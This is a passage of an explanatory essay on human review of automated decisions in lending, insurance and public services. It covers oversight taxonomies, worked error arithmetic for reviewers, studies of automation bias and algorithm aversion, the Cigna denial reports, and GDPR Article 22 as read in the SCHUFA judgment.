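# Human intervention in automated digital services and where standards can replace it

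## What counts as human intervention, and what a standard is

Human intervention in automated digital services is any act by which a person approves, changes, stops or reverses what an automated system does. Banks, online platforms, payment firms and public agencies run systems that refuse loans, remove posts, release money or stop benefits, often with nobody looking at the individual case. Legislators have mostly responded by requiring a person somewhere in the process. Human review takes time, and the person may not notice the mistake, so firms and regulators also write down in advance what the system may do, in a technical standard, a numeric limit or a test procedure, and then let it run. Whether this can replace the person depends on what the person was there to do and on the kind of rule used instead.

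A loan applicant fills in a form on a bank's website, a scoring model turns the answers into a number, and a program compares the number with a cut-off and sends a refusal. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes a simple error in which somebody enters the applicant's age incorrectly and the system classes an adult as ineligible for credit. A person looking at the applicant's photograph might have spotted the error at once.

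That person could intervene at several points. A credit manager picks the cut-off before any application arrives. A loan officer may have to sign each refusal before it goes out. A supervisor may watch the decisions on a screen and halt them if refusals suddenly double. After a refusal goes out, the applicant can complain and an employee can reopen the file, or an auditor can sample last month's refusals and find the wrong birth dates.

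### Before, during and after

The loan officer's signature is an example of *prior approval*, in which a person must agree before the system's output takes effect (lawyers also call this ex-ante oversight). In *live monitoring*, a person watches the system run and can step in, but individual outputs take effect without prior approval. In *later review*, a person re-examines an output after it has taken effect, because somebody complained or the case was part of a sample.

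The timing of human intervention matters to the person affected. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats real-time supervision as the most consequential kind, since an operator can still step in before the output does any harm, which a later review cannot do. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) describes the "after" stage as looking at a system's past actions, as opposed to controlling and changing its outputs. This is slightly too narrow for a complaints desk, which can reverse a refusal and grant a loan, though it cannot undo the weeks the applicant spent without the money. Schwemer and Koivisto raise the same doubt about online platforms in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025). EU law guarantees qualified staff at the complaint stage, but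 they think it unclear whether that is enough to correct errors or prevent harm once an automated system has already removed the content.

Policy documents mostly use different terms, describing people as "in", "on" or "in command of" a loop. The *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), a self-assessment checklist by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed, defines all three. *Human in the loop* is the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle. *Human on the loop* is the capability to intervene during the design cycle and to monitor the system's operation. *Human in command* is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and to decide when, or whether, to use it. The checklist also includes a question about a "stop button" or other procedure for safely aborting an operation.

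"In the loop" roughly corresponds to prior approval and "on the loop" to live monitoring. "In command" applies above the level of individual cases. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from the legal newsletter In Principle, gives the example of a system that decides employees' pay rises. The person in command checks only whether the overall results keep to a defined level of parity, not individual rises. Later review of a single decision has no separate label, though the expert group lists the ability to override a decision under "in command".

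The match is loose because the definitions are loose. The expert group's definition of "in the loop" requires only that a person be able to intervene in each decision, while In Principle requires a process that cannot finish without a person's conscious involvement. A bank that gives its loan officer ten minutes to veto each refusal meets the expert group's definition but not In Principle's.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would drop the loop metaphor for such systems. They point out that a remotely supervised robot has a real loop, in which information travels from the sensors to a controller and instructions travel back to the motors, whereas a loan refusal has no such return path. They also object on political grounds that companies and officials use the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure people without disclosing what the human does. They would have people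 ask design questions, such as whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or needs an instruction before it acts.

### Necessary steps and corrections

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their classification on the difference between two roles a person can have in a decision. A person is *necessary* (their word is "constitutive") if the process cannot produce an effective output without their contribution. A person is *corrective* if the process produces its output by default and the person can prevent, change or override it. They compare the necessary person to a gate and the corrective one to a switch.

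The easiest test is to ask what happens when the person does nothing. If a loan officer falls ill, refusals that need the officer's signature are not sent, while refusals that the officer has ten minutes to veto all go out. An influential scale of automation (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) places these two arrangements next to each other, at levels 5 and 6, as if the second were only slightly more automated. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between the two levels, and this example suggests they are right.

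A human step can be necessary without being useful. An officer who clicks "approve" all day without reading is a gate in the full causal sense, but Baum and Laux deny that this amounts to oversight. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. A well-prepared switch may therefore protect people better than a perfunctory gate. The EDPS takes a similar view in data protection, holding that a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, which is known as automation bias. A signature alone therefore does not settle whether a decision is a *solely automated decision*, meaning a decision about someone in which no person had a real influence on the outcome. The evidence on how often reviewers slide into merely signing is not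 encouraging.

Baum and Laux also include correcting a system in advance, which they call anticipatory. Their example is a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency. No passenger could react in time, but a person can adjust beforehand how sensitive the brakes are or at what distance they engage. The credit manager who picks the cut-off score also acts in advance. Such a choice counts as intervention rather than just design only if it concerns a system in use in a particular setting and people can look at the results and revise it.

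Standards and limits count as human intervention. When a bank replaces an officer's signature with a rule, people still make a judgment, but they make it earlier and about a whole class of cases instead of one applicant. The rule has to account in advance for anything that distinguishes an applicant from the class, or someone has to deal with it afterwards.

### Three things called standards

The word "standard" covers at least three kinds of rule, which leave very different amounts of work to the people applying them.

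A *technical standard* is a document that sets requirements or test methods. The EU's regulation on standardisation defines it as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated or continuous application, and with which compliance is not compulsory. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support EU legislation. Following one can bring a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities treat the follower as meeting the legal duties the standard covers. For a lending system, a technical standard could specify which events to log, how to measure the error rate on a test set, and how the stop function has to behave, all of which an engineer can build and test. A standard that only specifies how to measure the error rate does not settle whether a rate of, say, two per cent is acceptable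 to the people wrongly refused.

Even a numeric threshold written into law, such as a minimum age, a speed limit or a maximum sum, can require many further decisions before a machine can apply it. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that this is true of speed limits, and cite an experiment in which programmers had to turn a speeding violation into code. The programmers would have had to decide how far over the limit a driver must go and for how long, whether ten minutes of speeding is one violation or several, and how much measurement error to allow. Legislators leave such points to police officers, but a programmer has to settle them in advance.

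A program can also apply the law correctly to wrong data. If the law sets a minimum age of 18 for a loan and the file wrongly gives an adult applicant's age as 15, the program refuses the loan.

Drivers can break a legal speed limit, but a *hard limit* is enforced by software and the operator cannot override it. The EU's 2024 AI Act includes a related idea in a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The recital calls, where appropriate, for systems to have built-in constraints that they cannot override themselves and to respond to their human operators. Those constraints bind the system but not the operator, whereas a hard limit also binds the operator, even one with a good reason to make an exception.

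An *open legal norm*, such as the duty to take reasonable care, gives the programmer no figure at all. Courts supply the content, usually after something has gone wrong. According to the JOLT Digest, published by the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, they often rely on the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge. A party is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that checking an applicant's age by hand costs a bank 2 euros, that one file in a thousand has the age wrong, and that each such error costs the applicant 5,000 euros. The expected loss is 5 euros per file, more than the check costs, so leaving out the check is negligent. If the error cost the applicant only 1,000 euros, the expected loss would be 1 euro and the bank could skip the check.

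The arithmetic is simple, but the bank has to guess the three inputs when it designs the system, and a court may use different ones years later. The bank can instruct a language model to "act with reasonable care" and often get a sensible answer, but it has no way to test beforehand whether a judge will agree.

Some philosophers think the gap exists in principle, not only in practice. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that if human capacities for practical judgement were codifiable, people would probably already have coded them into the system or whatever supervises it. This is weak as a proof, since many codifiable things remain uncoded because nobody has paid for the work. It is more useful as a warning about open norms. When a company claims to have turned "reasonable care" into a checklist, somebody has chosen values for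 P and L, the probability and size of the harm, and that choice may be hard to find.

### What the person at the checkpoint does

Crootof and colleagues observe that policymakers who want a human in the loop seldom specify what the human is for. Their paper lists nine possible roles, some more worthwhile than others, and one person often fills several at once.

| Job | What the person contributes |
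|---|---|
| Correction | Catches a factual error, fits a general rule to an unusual case, or offsets a bias |
| Resilience | Takes over, or shuts the system down, when it malfunctions |
| Justification | Gives reasons that the affected person can accept or contest |
| Dignity | Treats the affected person as more than a data record |
| Accountability | Answers for the result, legally or morally |
| Stand-in | Serves as proof that somebody did something about the risk |
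| Friction | Slows the system down |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that automation would otherwise remove |
| Interface | Links the system to its users |

The main question for automated services is which parts of human intervention a standard can replace. The four that matter most to the person affected are catching errors, weighing unusual facts, hearing that person, and bearing responsibility.

Ordinary errors look like the most promising place for a standard to replace human intervention. A program that compares the age on a form with an identity record would catch a wrong birth date every time, while a tired loan officer would miss some. Such programs should be compared with real reviewers, who make mistakes. Crootof and colleagues cite Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment-benefit fraud, where a later audit found that 44 per cent of findings were wrong when a person was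 involved, compared with 93 per cent when no one was.

Unusual facts are harder to handle because whoever wrote the rule did not think of them. Crootof and colleagues describe a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, even though the program worked as designed. A doctor who knows the patient would adjust the estimate. A standard could require the program to ask about transfusions, but only if someone had thought of that question beforehand.

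Whether a procedure can give someone a hearing depends on why being heard matters. In the strong version of the argument from dignity, a human decision is more humane simply because a human makes it, so no standard can replace it. In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, human involvement matters because of what it makes possible, such as supplying context or letting the applicant contest the result. The weaker version leaves some room for a well-designed procedure, at least for collecting the applicant's side of the story.

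*Society-in-the-Loop* argues that having a person in the process reassures the public that somebody would bear the consequences of a mistake and so has a reason to avoid one. But the person nearest the machine may bear those consequences without having had any power over the machine. Crootof and colleagues call this a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The operator takes the blame, which shields the system and the people who designed and bought it. A standard could replace such an operator without reducing accountability to the public, provided that the law makes the company bear the loss.

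In the blog post *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer compares the human check on every decision to the old rule that held cars to walking pace behind a person on foot. Palmer argues that testing before deployment, live monitoring and automatic circuit breakers would control repeated errors better, as long as people have a clear way to contest a decision and get it corrected quickly. This is an opinion, and it may hold for some services but not others. Schwemer and Koivisto also distrust the assumption that a human must be the safer choice, and they ask whether the benchmark should be decision quality and error rates or something else.

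Five facts about each service make such a comparison possible.

1. Which human step existed before. A service that never had a reviewer has not lost one.
2. What replaced it: a technical standard, a numeric limit, a tested procedure, or nothing.
3. Which errors the replacement catches, and which ones the person used to catch that now get through.
4. What brings a person back. A *return trigger* is a condition, defined in advance, that stops the automation or restores the human step. The EDPS warns that a system may register high uncertainty and carry on regardless, unless its designers have built in an explicit way to hand the case over. The moment of handover counts too: *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found human help much less effective when an algorithm called for it only after the customer was already upset.
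5. Who bears the loss when the replacement fails. It may be the *provider*, in EU law the organisation that develops the system, or the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Where neither has to pay, the loss stays with the applicant who typed in the right age and got the refusal anyway.

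## How well human reviewers catch a machine's errors

A person who checks a machine's output can make two kinds of mistake. They can accept a wrong output, often out of automation bias, or change a correct one. The second mistake often goes with *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice even when it is good. To find out whether its reviewers are worth having, a bank or an insurer needs to know how often they make each kind of mistake, and how many errors the system makes without them.

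### The error arithmetic

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. Reviewers look at every decision. They catch 60 of the 200 errors (30 per cent) and wrongly overturn 98 of the 9,800 correct decisions (1 per cent). The number of errors afterwards is

200 − 60 + 98 = 238

which is 38 more than if nobody had looked. The reviewers need not be careless for this to happen, since they leave 99 out of every 100 correct decisions alone. But the system makes 49 correct decisions for each wrong one, so even a low rate of mistaken changes does a lot of damage.

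Let e be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

If a machine gets 2 per cent of its decisions wrong, reviewers correct more errors than they introduce only when the share of errors they catch is more than 49 times the share of correct decisions they overturn. In 10,000 decisions, 200 would be wrong and 9,800 correct. Reviewers who overturned 1 per cent of the correct decisions would make 98 mistaken changes, so they would have to catch at least 99 of the 200 errors. If they caught only 60, they would have to overturn fewer than 60 correct decisions, or about 0.6 per cent.

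The same reviewers also remove more errors than they add once the system gets more than about 3.2 per cent of its decisions wrong. In Michigan's benefit-fraud system, where an audit found 93 per cent of the fully automated findings wrong, even a reviewer deciding by coin toss would have removed far more errors than he or she added.

| Situation | Errors before review | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors after review |
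|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 200 | 60 | 98 | 238 |
| Reviewers catch half of the errors | 200 | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| Reviewers overturn only 0.5% of correct decisions | 200 | 60 | 49 | 189 |
| The system is wrong twice as often | 400 | 120 | 96 | 376 |
| Reviewers see only 500 flagged decisions | 200 | 36 | 4 | 168 |

The last row assumes that the system can flag its 500 least certain decisions and that these contain 120 of the 200 errors. The reviewers are no better at spotting errors than before, but they check a twentieth as many decisions, and nearly a quarter of those are wrong.

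Counting errors treats them as equally harmful, which they seldom are. Suppose the 200 errors are medical claims that an insurer should have paid, and the 98 mistaken changes are payments it did not owe. Since review corrects 60 of the errors, it is still worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as an unnecessary payment (98 divided by 60). Most patients would probably say it does, but the insurer, which usually designs the review, may disagree.

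### Doctors reading with a machine's advice

Medicine has the most detailed measurements, because a later operation or an expert panel can establish who was right. In a randomised crossover study, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals assessed the anterior cruciate ligament in the same 200 knee scans twice, 14 days apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis on the screen and once without it. The researchers showed a confidence level next to each AI diagnosis and warned the clinicians not to rely on the diagnosis when confidence was low.

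The AI raised the clinicians' accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent and cut the average reading time from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds. In 833 of the 8,000 readings, a clinician who had been wrong alone was right with the AI. In 132 readings, a clinician who had been right alone switched to the AI's wrong answer, and these made up 45.5 per cent of the remaining errors. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, who all denied that the AI had misled them.

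The clinicians in the study can also be treated as reviewers of the AI. The AI's diagnosis was wrong in 9.1 per cent of readings. The clinicians gave the right answer in about two thirds of those and departed from a correct AI diagnosis in about 0.7 per cent of the rest. Their catch rate was about 100 times their rate of mistaken changes. At an error rate of 9.1 per cent, review reduces errors if that ratio is above about 10. Together, the AI and the clinicians made errors in 3.6 per cent of readings, fewer than either alone. Reviewers this good would reduce the 200 errors in the 10,000 decisions above to about 130.

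These reviewers had advantages that a claims handler seldom has. They could do the whole task without the machine, they saw the scan as well as the machine's result, and nearly all the specialists among them were right without help. The setting was also artificial, with 200 scans, a single question and no patient present.

The researchers then used the clinicians' existing answers to estimate what would happen if the system withheld its diagnosis whenever its score fell in an uncertain middle range, which affected 16 of the 200 scans. Switches to a wrong answer would have fallen from 132 to 77, and helpful corrections only from 833 to 806. The researchers did not run a third round to test this, but it is still a worked example of a return trigger, with a numeric limit on the machine's score determining when the clinician works alone.

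Other experiments show reviewers doing much worse, particularly when they have first come to trust the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a reader study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as the output of a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions, which were all correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. Because the suggestions were made up, the study shows how strongly trust can influence readers but gives little evidence of how often this happens in a clinic.

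Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed cases with advice from a language model. Those who received flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9 per cent for those who received error-free advice, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) reports a larger drop, from 62.5 per cent when the decision support was right to 40.0 per cent when it was wrong. That comparison is weaker evidence, because a machine may make most of its errors on cases that people also find hard.

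*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3 per cent. The researchers counted 12 readings in which adopting a wrong AI answer did harm. That is 0.2 per cent of all readings, a negligible risk for the average patient, but one in ten of the readings where the AI was wrong. The equivalent share in the knee study was nearly one in five. An accurate machine makes automation bias rare overall, but it does not necessarily make reviewers more alert.

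The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work and when they viewed AI more favourably. Many review screens have one button for "approve" but require a form for "reject". People who approve an AI agent's actions one after another may well let errors through in the same way.

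Most of this evidence concerns advice that somebody sees and wrongly follows. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares US Military Academy cadets with the general public, acknowledges that its design captures only these "errors of commission". A reviewer can also miss a problem because the machine never flagged it. For example, when a fraud filter wrongly lets a payment through, no reviewer sees the case.

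### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The largest test of reviewers in ordinary business decisions comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) examined whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating.

The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. Each solved as many addition problems as possible in five minutes, as a proxy for job performance. Each also received some money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to pay back, as a proxy for repaying a loan. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other facts, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left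 out gender and nationality.

In the experiment, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. One group decided alone, one saw grades from a fair model and one saw grades from a generic model. The researchers warned the generic-model group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

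The warning made no visible difference. Professionals given the generic model followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. Those who decided without a model slightly favoured women, while those who used the generic model were biased against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

Yet even when the model's overall grade put one applicant two steps ahead, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the model. The researchers conclude that this was algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The results look like some of each, since the professionals took on the model's prejudice even though they followed its advice too little to profit from its accuracy.

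The stakes in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues were a few euros, and no real applicant lost a job, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a bank. Their follow-up interviews with 13 participants suggest why review might fail there too. The participants saw themselves as representing their employer and put the company's interests before their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

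### What the averages show

Single experiments can support almost any position, so pooled results carry more weight. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which gives the gap between two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, person or machine, working alone (g = −0.23).

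The average combines two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone on tasks where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Their explanation is that only people who are good at a task know when to distrust the machine. In over 95 per cent of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision, as a reviewer does when approval is required in advance.

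Those experiments used mostly older, non-generative AI. The October 2026 update covers generative systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for, read and code the studies, which yielded 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments test the AI by itself. The human checks on the agents' work were also small. But the new set of papers hardly overlaps with the old one, so the agreement between them gives the findings some support.

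In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although two readings of the same X-ray rely partly on the same evidence. The researchers conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, it is best to send each case to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person with AI advice. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although its analysis of such factors is exploratory.

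One objection is that laboratory studies do not give people a fair chance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examined whether the set-up of the studies behind the 2024 analysis explains part of the loss, since people decide better with experience and feedback on outcomes. This is plausible, and a reviewer with a year of good feedback might do better than these averages. However, the bankers and recruiters in the Commission's experiment reported getting no such feedback.

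### Review as a formality

All these experiments assume that the reviewer looks at the case, but doctors at the American health insurer Cigna may not have done so. Insurance laws in many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and regulators told the news organisation ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and the coverage policy. ProPublica reported in 2023, citing company documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

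At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 cases received about 100 hours of medical attention in total. No doctor can open a patient file in 1.2 seconds. The insurer still had doctors sign the decisions but had dropped the examination, so "automation bias" hardly describes what happened. In the example above, such reviewers would catch almost none of the 200 errors and overturn almost no decisions, leaving about 200 errors in place. The patient bears the loss unless someone challenges the denial.

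Patients are now trying to shift that loss to the insurer. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs in one lawsuit asked a California federal court to let them represent a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). They allege that Cigna unlawfully used an automated tool to deny their claims.

### Arguments for replacing reviewers, and replies

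Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, would see the Cigna signature as a predictable result of rules that require human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that these rules rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that the rules also do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and escape blame for the results by pointing to the person who checks it. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review before the system starts. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, similarly argues that human overseers should be used only where they have been proven to prevent harm in the case at hand.

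Green concludes that if reviewers turn out to be useless, the agency can no longer use them to justify running the system. People who want to remove reviewers sometimes cite Green, but this conclusion does not quite support running the system without them.

Palmer, who argues for testing, monitoring and circuit breakers, wants fewer reviewers. He accepts the usual requirements that a reviewer should have the authority to change a result, understand the system and form an independent view. But he would apply them to the oversight arrangements as a whole, not to a person reviewing each decision. He also suggests that a genuinely different AI model could do the independent checking.

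A second model does not tire, but it may make the same errors as the first. Vaccaro and colleagues used a model from another family to audit their own pipeline, and they caution that models from different families may still make similar errors. Circuit breakers respond to patterns, such as a sudden doubling of refusals, so they may miss 200 errors scattered over 10,000 decisions. Palmer relies on people to contest those errors, which works only for people who notice the error and have time to complain.

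In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law scholar Aziz Huq questions whether a human decision is the right thing to ask for and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. In statistics, a score is calibrated if, for example, about 10 per cent of the applicants given a 10 per cent risk of default do default. Huq uses the term more broadly, to include due process, privacy and equality. The broader meaning is needed because statistical calibration alone guarantees little. A lender that gave every applicant the average risk would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not distinguish between applicants. Calibration also applies to groups, so a calibrated score can still be wrong for an applicant whose file lists the wrong age.

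The argument from dignity does not depend on error rates, so the difference between 238 and 200 will not sway someone who believes that people are owed a human hearing. But the argument supports fewer, longer encounters, not 1.2-second reviews in which nobody is heard. Palmer concedes that for a small class of decisions that seriously affect someone, the right control is a human who can hear that person and change the outcome.

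The need to hold someone responsible is a weaker reason to keep a reviewer on every case. A reviewer without the time or power to get the result right only takes the blame for the machine's errors, a role known as a "moral crumple zone", and the law can make the company bear the loss directly.

The argument for human review is stronger in unusual cases, where there is evidence of what people contribute. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists performed better when given contextual information that the AI lacked, but not when given the AI's predictions. In a case study of lending, the Berlin research institute HIIG also considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit cases. Human review helps when the reviewer knows something the machine does not. A loan officer can learn more by telephoning the applicant, but one who sees only the model's inputs and score has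 only intuition to add. The professionals in the Commission's experiment used their discretion partly to favour the kind of applicant they already preferred.

The last reply is that poor review may be a fault of its design. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* gives a fairly concrete idea of better design. It includes:

- a maximum workload for each shift
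- regular tests of how operators decide without the machine
- measurement of the error detection rate and of how often operators override the system
- deliberately planted anomalies, with a record of who spots them and how fast
- analysis of a sample of decision logs, for example 10 per cent.

Cigna's process would fail on the first item. At three minutes a case, a doctor could review 160 claims in an eight-hour shift, so 300,000 claims would take 1,875 shifts. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's account of its experiment, also calls for moving from individual overseers to an integrated system, with guidelines on when to override the machine and data for decision-makers on their own performance.

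Planted errors measure the catch rate, c, directly. If reviewers spot 30 out of 100, the true rate probably lies between about 21 and 40 per cent. The rate of mistaken changes, f, is harder to measure. If it is 1 per cent, reviewers would wrongly reverse on average only one in a hundred correct decisions, so a firm would have to plant thousands of correct decisions or have a second person check every override. A firm that tracks only how many errors its reviewers find could report steady improvement while mistaken changes raised the total number of errors.

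Better design has a limit, and the EDPS itself says that a system should not go into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. Article 14 of the AI Act calls for overseers who are aware of automation bias but does not specify how well they must perform. The reviewers in the worked example help only when the system gets more than 3.2 per cent of its decisions wrong, and at that rate a lender might reasonably withdraw the system instead. Below that rate, they would help only if they became more accurate or saw only the cases in which errors are common.

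## Credit scores and the right to a human reviewer

When a program refuses someone a loan in the EU, the applicant may have a legal right to have a person review the case. The right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of January 1978 that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. An EU directive extended the principle to other decisions in 1995, and the GDPR kept it.

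### What Article 22 forbids and allows

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

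The word "right" suggests that the applicant has to claim it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, disagreed. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the judges treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A bank that lets a program refuse loans is therefore in breach from the first refusal, unless it can rely on one of three exceptions:

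- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent.

If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, the firm also needs explicit consent to that use or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

A firm that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not list these rights for decisions that national law authorises, but the CJEU held that such a law must include them too.

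A lender therefore has two lawful options. It can have a person with real influence over the outcome approve each decision beforehand, so that the decision is not solely automated and the prohibition does not apply. Or it can rely on an exception to the prohibition, skip prior approval, and offer later review to people who ask for it.

The GDPR's preamble also calls for measures that resemble technical standards. Firms should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correct inaccurate data, minimise the risk of errors and prevent discrimination. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must require these measures as well as the right to human intervention. Under current EU law, a lender must therefore provide a human reviewer even if its scoring model is well tested.

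### When the score is the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA predicts whether someone will repay from how people with similar characteristics behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase the parts she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

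If the judges had accepted that argument, OQ might not have been able to get a full explanation from either company. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, because it had made no "decision", and the lender generally would not have known how the score was calculated. To avoid this gap, the judges read "decision" broadly and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A credit agency in that position must qualify for one of the three exceptions and explain the score to applicants who ask.

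The ruling depends on the referring German court's factual finding that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on this description. The CJEU did not itself investigate lending practice, and it gave no percentage above which a bank's reliance on a score becomes strong.

Suppose a bank clerk sees each credit score and signs each decision. Out of 1,000 applicants with an insufficient score, the clerk refuses 985. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the agency's score almost certainly counts as an automated decision, even though the clerk signed every refusal.

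The clerk's record does not show whether the signature was worthless. The reviewers in the earlier example changed 158 of 10,000 decisions, so they agreed with the machine 98.4 per cent of the time, and they left 238 errors. A clerk who changed 158 decisions and was right every time would have agreed with the machine just as often but left only 42 errors. An inspector who saw only the rate of agreement could not tell the clerk from the reviewers.

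How a bank clerk reviews a credit score matters less for the agency than for the bank. The agency has to explain its score because the score has so much influence, and the applicant needs that explanation just as much when a careful clerk agrees with the score. Whether the bank's own decision is solely automated depends on what the clerk does with each file.

German law also shows how a written rule can do part of the clerk's work. Section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act allows firms to use a score only if the data are demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method, and it prohibits scores based on addresses alone. It also limits which unpaid debts an agency may count. An unpaid bill with no court judgment behind it can count if, for example:

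- the creditor has sent at least two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier
- the creditor has warned the debtor that a credit agency might take the bill into account
- the debtor has not disputed it.

A loan officer who phoned an applicant might learn that the applicant was disputing an unpaid bill with a builder. The German rule keeps such a bill out of the score from the start, for every applicant, provided the creditor reports the dispute. It does not help an applicant whose file contains somebody else's debts, unless that person was also told and objected. The referring court doubted that Section 31 satisfied Article 22, because it regulates how firms use a score, not how an agency produces one. The CJEU added that national law cannot authorise scoring that breaches the GDPR's general requirements, which include keeping data accurate.

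### What the applicant is entitled to know

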